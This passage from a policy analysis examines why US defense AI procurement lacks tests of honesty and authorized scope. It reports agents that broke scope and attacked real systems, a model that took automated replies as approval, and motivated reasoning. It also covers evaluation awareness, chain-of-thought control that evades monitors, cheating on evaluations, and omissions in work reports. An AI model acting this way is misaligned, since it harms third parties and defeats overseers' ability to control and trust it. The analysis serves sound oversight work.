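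Several proposals would require testing, but for dangerous capabilities rather than deceptive or unauthorized behavior. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. In May, the advocacy group ARI had proposed that large developers pass a government review to be eligible for federal contracts, as CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported. That review also concerned cyberattacks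 and weapons, so Developer B's agent could pass both reviews if it lacked those capabilities.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would regulate frontier developers whether or not they sell to the Pentagon, comes closest to combining the two duties. Crowell & Moring reports that it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. An auditor could find that a developer had checked only 20 runs. The firm's summary does not mention whether audits would cover deception.

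### Objections and replies

We found no public statement by a contractor against S. 4656 or S. 5601, though companies may have objected privately to the committees. The arguments below are ones they would probably make, and we compare them with what the sponsors have written and said.

The most obvious objection is that "concerning" and "deceptive" have no agreed thresholds, so a cautious company might report every odd output while a bolder one reported nothing. Lyskawa raised a similar worry about the truth-seeking clauses. Gillibrand anticipated the objection in S. 4656 by requiring the guidance to give examples and reduce contractors' uncertainty. Good guidance would help, but the clause could enter new contracts up to 60 days before the guidance was due.

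Companies would also worry about disclosing secrets. A report on how a model evaded its safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and details of testing could help a competitor. S. 4656 requires the Secretary to set up procedures that protect trade secrets and information about vulnerabilities, and it preserves legal privileges. Cost is a weaker objection, at least to S. 5601, because a company with $100 million in defense AI contracts can afford to prepare a certificate every 90 days. However, the $100 million threshold means that a small firm could supply an agent with wide permissions and never have to file a certificate.

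A developer might also argue that it already monitors its models and that the government should rely on its program. Banks addressed the security side of this argument in an October letter to Hegseth and Vought, described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He acknowledged that the leading companies have internal security programs but argued that private industry could not deal adequately with the threat alone, citing a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage. His argument is strong for spying, because a foreign intelligence service has resources that a company lacks. It applies less directly to a model's conduct, which developers usually know more about than the department does. The better argument for disclosing that conduct is that the buyer bears the consequences of a false report and can't see the developer's test results.

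Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her bills would require companies to report guardrail failures. They would do little to help a company that wants to report problems openly but fears losing business to a rival that tests less. The House draft would ban punishing good-faith reports, which would reduce that fear. The Senate sponsors could add the same protection to their reporting clause.

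## What outside tests found in the same developers' models

Neither Senate bill would require a developer to look for deceptive or unauthorized behavior. Outside testers have already looked for it in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four developers that won CDAO awards in 2025, and have published enough about their methods for a contracting office to copy them. A contract could set pass marks today for some of the properties they measured, but pass marks for others would give the office false confidence.

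### The incidents of July 2026

Much of the testing followed a series of incidents in which agents went beyond the tasks their testers had set. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, as Forlini recounts in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). The agents had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its own evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

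The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then found a similar failure in its own tests. It is separate from the American office that once had the same initials. It gave several models a challenge on a simulated network, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test.

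The instructions may have been part of the cause. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. UK AISI accepts this as a possible cause. A defense office could easily make the same mistake by listing the databases an agent may search and not addressing anything else.

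Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the total combines several models, so this isn't a failure rate for any one of them. To compare models, a tester has to put each through the same situations.

### A simulated test of authorized scope

UK AISI built such a test from the July incidents. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to write 100 scenarios. In each, an agent must solve a hard cybersecurity challenge on a listed set of networks, usually starting from a summary of failed attempts. Internet access appears to be on by accident. A second language model simulates the computer, inventing a realistic result for every command, so no command reaches a real system.

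The researchers ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run, and recorded how far the agent went toward a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Researching an outside project or preparing an attack privately affects nobody, but the later stages affect other people because the agent deceives the project's developers and finally tries to deliver the code.

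UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the model reached the final stage in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 (about 8%) with it. This is probably the most practical result for a contracting office, because the sentence is easy to add. It did not eliminate the problem, however, and with so few runs, the true rate on those scenarios with the sentence added could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

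Astra also requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs of the same ten scenarios. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs Astra treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking makes an agent easier to supervise only if a person reads the question. A military command that leaves an agent running overnight with a similar automatic reply could approve an action that nobody has considered. A buyer's version of the test should therefore include some runs in which an operator answers no.

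These rates don't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behavior and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of it. Some runs also ended while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The test conditions are much closer to those of a cyber unit that asks the vendor to loosen these restrictions than to those of an office that uses Astra to summarize documents with the classifiers on.

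In November UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for eight models on the same test. The rates for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than in September. The researchers also read each model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task, to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
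|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
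| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters when comparing the two models that scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go further if the attack were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, which is what a buyer would want. But the researchers found signs that it and other recent Anthropic models suspected that their conduct was being tested.

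All eight models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an office buying from Google or xAI would have to commission the test itself.

### Asking a model and watching it work

A vendor could offer evidence that is easier to gather by asking the model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how well such answers predict what a model does. They went back to the worst July run, stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and edited the summary the model was working from. Each edit added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the rules.

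After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue with the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they added a section telling it in capital letters not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

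The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for any purchasing rule that scores answers to prompts, as the Pentagon's truth-seeking language and planned objectivity benchmarks seem to do. A model could answer every question about its authorized scope correctly and still exceed that scope when a task gets hard.

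Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified, in any model, pointed toward the maintainer being simulated, the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It makes supervision harder because someone who reads only the model's explanation may find it reassuring. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged the behavior in its incidents.

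### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra with opposite results

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. On UK AISI's test, however, Astra did several times worse than Sol.

Both results may be correct, because the two organizations used different scenarios and an agent may respect its limits in one kind of situation but not in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results from more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Astra could therefore be the better choice for most office work but the worse one for a unit that gives agents hard security problems.

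Another possible explanation is that a developer's tests resemble its training. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them relates to both training and the Hugging Face incident. It also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A developer is right to train its next model to avoid a past incident, but if the next test is similar to that training, a score of zero is weaker evidence about situations the developer didn't anticipate.

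The two models rank in opposite order on the vendor's figures and on UK AISI's. This is a strong reason for the buyer to write its own scenarios and keep them from the developer, as *DoD Manual 5000.101* already tells testers to do with data for other kinds of AI.

### What models know about being tested

UK AISI's researchers separate simulation awareness from evaluation awareness because the two bias a test in opposite directions. A model with simulation awareness recognizes that the systems around it are fake, so it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test then overstates the danger. A model with evaluation awareness may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

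Simulation awareness mostly affects the results for Astra. In the November study, it stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for every other model. Astra's 32% result may be too high if it attacked targets it believed to be fake. Souly and colleagues argue that it still broke its instructions, since the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real. They also found that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of its evidence for a simulation was false. In one case, it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and was therefore synthetic.

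The July incident further weakens the defense, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has said it is in a simulation. The military has a particular reason to follow this advice, because its staff regularly practice on copies of live networks, and an agent that mistook a live network for a copy could disable accounts that people were using.

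Evaluation awareness is the harder problem for a buyer because it makes good results unreliable. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterward. Later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better alignment rather than better detection of tests.

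Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer reported the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. Nobody has shown that it does, but the usual way to check, reading the model's chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI says in its system card that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Testers who count awareness by reading the chain of thought will miss any that a model doesn't write down, so a figure such as 41.1% is best read as a minimum.

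According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Cheating and false reports

A model's conduct can also distort measurements of its abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

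METR had three ways to treat the runs in which it detected cheating, and they produced very different scores.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

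METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Two vendors with equally capable models could honestly report scores that differ by a factor of more than 20 because one counted cheating as success. A contract that asks for a capability score should therefore specify how to count cheating and require the cheating rate alongside the score. The problem extends beyond METR's tasks, since UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

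METR tested Sol's capabilities, not its alignment, but it noted from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI had shared that the model also concealed misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. It would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer such problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misconduct is therefore not proof of improvement.

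METR's independence had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. The department could avoid this in its own agreements by giving outside testers the right to send it their full findings, even if the public sees only part of them.

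The clearest case of an alignment test affecting a product came from a developer's own testing. In September OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization and on how it described its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions, and an agency that wants agents to finish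 long tasks will face the same choice.

Jain's two complaints are about agentic conduct and honesty, the two properties missing from the Pentagon's own tests. The decision also shows that a developer can measure these properties well enough to hold back a valuable product. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, and the news accounts don't give a number for it, so a buyer can't tell how far the model fell short.

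OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after dropping its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The agent that checked 25 of 40 spare parts and reported all 40 clear would be an extreme example. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the department would aim to deploy this model to users by December 17. An official could ask OpenAI for the omission rate before then, since the company must have measured it to make the comparison.

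### How many clean runs a buyer needs

Suppose an office wants to know how often an agent falsely reports its own work. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false reports in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With 300 clean runs, the bound is almost exactly 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates the bound.

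A 1% failure rate would still mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses, and GenAI.mil probably sees that many uses in a day, given its number of weekly users. The office would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%, or 100 failures in 100,000 uses.

Evaluation awareness weakens the result, because a clean run gives little evidence of how the agent behaves in use if the agent recognized the run as a test. If it recognized 60 of the 300 runs, discarding them leaves 240 and raises the bound to 1.25%. If it recognized 41.1%, the rate Apollo found for Astra, about 177 runs would remain and the bound would be about 1.7%. The office should discard only clean runs, because an agent that misreports its work while it knows it is being tested has still failed.

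This correction works only when the office can detect that the agent recognized a test. If the agent recognizes a test but doesn't write that it has, its run stays in the sample and the bound is too low. Extra runs would not fix this. The office would have to make the tests harder to recognize, for example by building them from its own past tasks and mixing them into real work.

Repeated scenarios cause a similar problem. An office might reach 300 runs by testing 60 scenarios five times each, as UK AISI ran each of its scenarios five times. If the agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, the office would have only 60 independent results, and the bound would be about 5%. The true bound would lie between that and the bound for 300 independent runs, so a contract should specify the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

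A vendor could also object that allowing no false reports in 300 runs is harsh. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% limit, would make at least one false report, and be rejected, about 45% of the time. The office could instead use 1,000 runs and accept up to four false reports. A pass would still support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, and the agent with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. The longer test costs more, but it is fairer to good vendors without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

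### Which properties could carry a pass mark

An office could set a pass mark now for false reports about an agent's own actions, because software can check most reports against the log and leave only doubtful cases, such as vague wording, to a human reviewer. The office needs tasks the vendor has not seen, logs that its own software keeps, and a fixed number of allowed failures. The tasks can be ordinary, since ordinary tasks take little work to write and are probably harder to recognize as tests than an elaborate simulated attack.

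The office could also set a pass mark for staying within authorized scope on routine work, provided that it lists what the agent may open or change and states that everything else is off limits. The tester would plant files and tools outside that list and count how often the agent uses them. For agents that attack or defend networks, failing a simulation like UK AISI's would be a good reason to reject the agent or demand stronger controls, but passing would not be enough to approve it, because a capable model may have recognized the test.

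A contract could set a pass mark for a capability score only if it specified how to treat cheating. It could also set a pass mark for the cheating rate.

Goal stability is not ready for a pass mark, because no one has a reliable way to convince a model that nobody is watching when it suspects a test as often as Astra does. Intent to deceive can't have a pass mark either, because the evidence for it comes mostly from a model's chain of thought. Astra has become better at controlling its chain of thought, and a buyer may never receive it.

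Evaluation awareness is the worst candidate for a contract limit. A maximum rate would give vendors a reason to train models not to mention that they suspect a test, and the office would lose the only sign of awareness it can count. It would do better to require vendors to disclose the rate, without penalizing high rates, and use it to correct the other results.

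## Why requirements have or have not appeared

An office could set a pass mark today on tests of whether an agent falsely reports its own actions, but none of the six cases includes one. The table lists the answers to the five questions for each case, as far as they can be found in public documents.

| Case | Property examined | Who examines it | Public pass mark | Does it bind? | What follows failure |
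|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own tests, 2023–2026 | Accuracy, bias, resistance to attack; agents' work from 2026 | Department staff, clinicians, contractors | None | No | A model card, report or playbook |
| Developer contracts, 2025–2026 | Security and task performance (Claude); few refusals and tested autonomous systems (OpenAI) | The department and cloud providers for Claude; not public for OpenAI | None | OpenAI's testing clause does | Claude needed approval before use; no remedy published for OpenAI |
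| "Truth-seeking" clauses, October 2026 | Truthful, politically neutral answers | Vendors supply documents; users complain | None | Yes, in covered contracts | Written notice, a reply within 15 business days, possible termination |
| Section 1533, December 2025 | Performance, security, ethical principles; honesty optional | The department, with help from other agencies | None | The department, not vendors | A briefing to Congress |
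| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Security and functionality | Agencies, with methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | None | Agencies | None stated for a failed test |
| Pending bills, 2026 | Deceptive or unauthorized behavior, once someone discovers it | Mostly the developer | None | Not law | A report; under the House draft, a verified fix for the worst incidents |

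The entry on refusals became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records show the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon was therefore willing to ask a vendor for a particular behavior, in this case compliance.

A good explanation has to account for why officials asked for neutral answers and rare refusals but not accurate reports. Almost any obstacle could explain the missing honesty tests alone, but fewer can explain why the other conditions appeared without them. The comparison covers only six cases, and some of the same officials shaped several of them, so it can weaken an explanation but can't prove one.

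### Speed

Urgency is the best documented explanation because officials have offered it themselves. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has emphasized that the department historically deployed too little AI and now needs to integrate it quickly. In a notice carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the CDAO, under its new name, describes its job as putting tools in warfighters' hands "at speed and scale."

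Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a January 2026 speech, listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers are "now treated as operational risks". The speech, like his memorandum, leaves unclear whether the barrier is testing itself or whatever slows it down. But he also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", and a tester who finds that an agent invents searches may well hold up its deployment.

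Urgency alone doesn't explain the department's requirements, because it would lead the department to add few conditions and drop some that it had. The June 2026 memorandum fits this pattern, since Trump discarded the layered reviews before deployment that Biden had required, as Small Wars Journal notes. But the truth-seeking clauses added paperwork, a complaint process and grounds for termination, and Hegseth ordered benchmarks of objectivity in the same memorandum that set the 30-day rule. Urgency better explains which conditions survive. A vendor can attach a system card to its bid, and complaints arrive after delivery, so neither delays fielding. A test before delivery delays fielding unless someone has built it in advance.

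The department's organization may also weaken testing. The team that can waive requirements and the CDAO, which must lead the assessment framework, both sit under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. S. 4656 would send developers' reports of deceptive behavior to the same under secretary, so one official would oversee the waivers, the tests and the reports. The effect on testing is an inference, since public accounts of the team don't mention a language-model test that it has waived. The team cannot waive a statute, however, so an honesty test required by law would be safer than one required only by department policy.

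The best reply to the argument from urgency is that distrust also causes delays. The Federation of American Scientists cites a DARPA program in which expert test pilots often overrode an autonomous air-combat system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. An analyst who catches an agent reporting a search it never ran may start rechecking every search, and then the agent saves no time. Money is a smaller obstacle. The federation proposed adding $10 million, or 1.25% of the combined ceiling of the four 2025 awards, to the department's testing and research budget.

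### Immature measurement

The operational testing manual excluded generative AI until test procedures matured, which documents this explanation for the department's own tests. Applying it to the bills is an inference. Legislators who doubted the measurements would probably ask for reports before setting pass marks, because a developer can describe an incident without an agreed scale. Both Senate bills take that approach.

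But the same doubts should have kept the truth-seeking clauses out of contracts. A critic quoted by the R Street Institute asks, "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" There is no agreed answer. Software can usually check the log to see whether an agent ran a search, but officials left that more precise property out of contracts while including truth-seeking.

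A defender of the department could reply that a test good enough for researchers may not be good enough for a contract. An officer who rejects a model has to justify the result to the vendor's lawyers, who will ask whether the tasks were realistic, whether the judging software misread a log and whether the sample was large enough. The department has little experience defending an honesty score against such questions. This is a good reason to begin by requiring vendors to submit a score with each new version and to add penalties later, but a much weaker reason to require nothing, especially for false reports, which are easier to test for than goal stability.

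A staff shortage makes the problem worse, because even a mature method needs testers. Officials working on AI projects told GAO that more access to staff who know the department's AI guidelines would help them apply the guidelines, according to KJZZ. Most positions in the division that should provide this help were vacant.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

The department buys frontier models largely as commercial products, which limits its access to information about them. Defense rules for commercial software start from the license the vendor offers its other customers, which rarely includes the vendor's internal test records. When the department instead pays a company to write software, it normally receives broad rights in the code and can arrange to attend the company's trials. Other transaction agreements have no standard license terms, so the department's rights depend on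 what it negotiates.

| Evidence about a model | Who usually holds it | How the department could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own honesty and scope tests | The developer | Ask before award, or require them in the contract |
| Logs of an agent on a network the developer can't reach | The department | Keep and read its own records |
| Logs of an agent in the vendor's cloud | The vendor, unless the contract says otherwise | An audit or data clause |
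| Full findings of an outside tester | The tester, often under a nondisclosure agreement | The developer's consent, in advance |
| Weights and training data | The developer | Negotiation, usually difficult |

The October guidance helps officials learn about the developer's own tests. According to MeriTalk, it lets them ask for information about a model's evaluations, though a vendor could answer with a summary. Officials have the most leverage before the award, when several companies want the contract. The Federation of American Scientists would require vendors to take part in benchmarking their proposed products at that stage.

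The Defense Department set out its strategy for rights in AI systems in an August 2025 supplement to its intellectual property guidebook. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the objective as obtaining the rights needed to "use, maintain, repair, and upgrade" AI systems over their lives. An official could ask for the vendor's test results on the grounds that nobody can repair a fault without the records that document it, but the vendor would probably offer to do the repair itself.

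The June 2026 White House memorandum requires that the government know about and approve material changes to a model, but it doesn't entitle the government to the results that led to a change. It also tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Government staff could learn a lot about a model's behavior from these exercises, but the partnerships exist to protect the companies' technology from theft and misuse, and a company can decline to take part.

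One would expect commercial buying to produce rules that collect documents from vendors instead of measuring models. The truth-seeking clauses do this, and the Senate bills similarly rely on what developers choose to find. But commercial buying doesn't explain why the department hasn't run honesty tests itself, since standard commercial terms let the government inspect and test what a vendor delivers, and the department did evaluate each new Claude model before using it. The limits on a buyer's rights are documented, but their role in the missing tests is inferred and probably modest. They matter more for problems that appeared only in training, which a buyer may never reproduce.

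### A vendor's values and a commander's orders

Hegseth has also objected to limits set by vendors. In his January 12 speech he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). His memorandum three days earlier had put vendors' usage policies in the same paragraph as ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Both give developers influence over the military's tools. An official who shares his objection may take "alignment evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model holds its developer's values, especially after the dispute with Anthropic.

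This is the best explanation of the conditions that did appear. Neutral answers, rare refusals, "any lawful use" and the ban on vendors disabling a system all reduce the developer's control and increase the department's. It explains the missing requirements less well, because the department's 2024 test instruments already had no public honesty test before Hegseth took office in January 2025. The public record contains no statement by an official that the department omitted such tests because of what "alignment" suggests, so that link is inferred.

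A commander needs honest reports from a model, regardless of whose values it has. A badly designed count of refusals could penalize honesty. Suppose an office asks two agents to run 100 searches each while one database is offline, so five of the searches can't run. The first agent reports five failures, and the second invents five results. If the tester counts every uncompleted request as a refusal, the first agent has a refusal rate of 5% and the second has 0%. A contract that rewards low refusal rates would favor the agent that invented results. The tester can avoid this by checking the log and counting searches an agent could not run separately from those it refused to run.

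### Reliability as a substitute

The way officials write rules suggests that some may believe reliability requirements and operational testing already cover false reports. That belief would be reasonable, because an agent that misstates its work has failed at part of its job and could fairly be called unreliable. Teams also look for problems without an honesty rule. Six of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. A separate test for every way a system can fail would make a test plan unmanageable.

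If false reports counted as a kind of unreliability, however, the more detailed documents should list them. In the June memorandum, Trump defines the response to an AI incident as dealing with degraded performance or the loss or spillage of data, including from malfunctions and attacks. An agent could open a file outside its authority without performing worse or losing any data. The Federation of American Scientists wants systems that "operate strictly within the scope of their intended use", but its examples of defense benchmarks are accuracy, adherence to rules of engagement, performance under stress, resistance to manipulation and response time. A tester could measure all of these without comparing an agent's report with its log.

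Gillibrand's bill requires testing for reliability but relies on contractors to report deceptive behavior. Realistic trials might catch some false reports, but the Defense Department's manual doesn't yet require such trials for language models.

### Requirements outside public view

Requirements may exist in classified or unpublished documents. If so, some should appear when such documents become public, and two disclosures in 2026 provide a partial test. The California lawsuit showed that the department evaluated Claude models on realistic tasks before approving them. Later, The Intercept obtained records about the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). These records included the request for few refusals.

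Each disclosure revealed attention to a model's behavior that the department's 2025 announcement had not mentioned. Unpublished conditions therefore exist, which makes the absence of an honesty test from the public record weaker evidence that none is required. However, the disclosures concerned task performance and compliance. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an essay hostile to the Pentagon's use of AI, also quotes contract wording about "risk forecasting" and the risks of "subsequent near-frontier AI models". If the quotation is accurate, developers may already have to help the department anticipate problems in their next models, which could include deception. But the essay is a weak source for what a contract requires.

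There may be more requirements that are not public, and no public document can settle whether there are. Trump ordered a classified annex to the June memorandum, and the new test methods are to be written "at appropriate classification levels". A single classified program could have a strict honesty test without outsiders knowing. A general rule would be harder to conceal, because every bidder would have to read it and law firms quickly advise clients about new federal terms.

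### Pressure toward requirements

The agent incidents of July 2026 do not explain most of the six cases, which came earlier. S. 4656 and the national security memorandum date from early June. S. 5601 and the October truth-seeking guidance came after the incidents, but the guidance carried out orders from 2025. The incidents may affect the next round of rules more than this one.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the June executive order and memorandum as signaling a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies had a relatively free hand. *Harden It or Ship It?*, advice to contractors from the law firm Ward & Berry, is less certain. It argues that the two directives work together on paper but in practice give companies and agencies competing instructions to secure AI and to adopt it faster. The security it describes is protection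 against cyber risk, so even the cautious half of the policy doesn't lead directly to testing whether models are honest.

Congress has pushed harder for requirements than the department has. According to Lawfare, the cautious provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act "arguably diverge" from the department's current approach. These include section 1533 and an order for each intelligence agency to track the trustworthiness, safety, transparency and other qualities of the AI it buys or builds. The fiscal 2027 draft from the House Armed Services Committee would go further. Its incident program would have to send Congress yearly reports with any recommendations for changes to testing and procurement, so a record of false reports could lead to a new purchasing rule. However, Congress left honesty out of section 1533, which weakens this explanation.

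Commanders' need for systems that stay within their orders may be the strongest pressure for requirements, because it doesn't conflict with the administration's objections to vendors. Trump told the Secretary of War to revise the directive on autonomous weapons so that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An agent that opens a database its orders don't cover violates that principle, as the department says a vendor does when it blocks a lawful order. An official who distrusts the word "alignment" could therefore demand a test of whether a system stays within its authorized scope, on grounds the White House has already accepted. The commanders' need is partly inferred, since it appears more in policy documents and analysts' proposals than in public statements by unit commanders.

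The directive covers weapons, so a scope test added to it would not apply to an agent that searches databases for an intelligence office. The House draft would extend the policy to AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development. Under that wording, the department would have to write testing and auditing requirements for the agent if its summaries helped choose targets, but the agent could still summarize shipping records for other purposes without meeting them.
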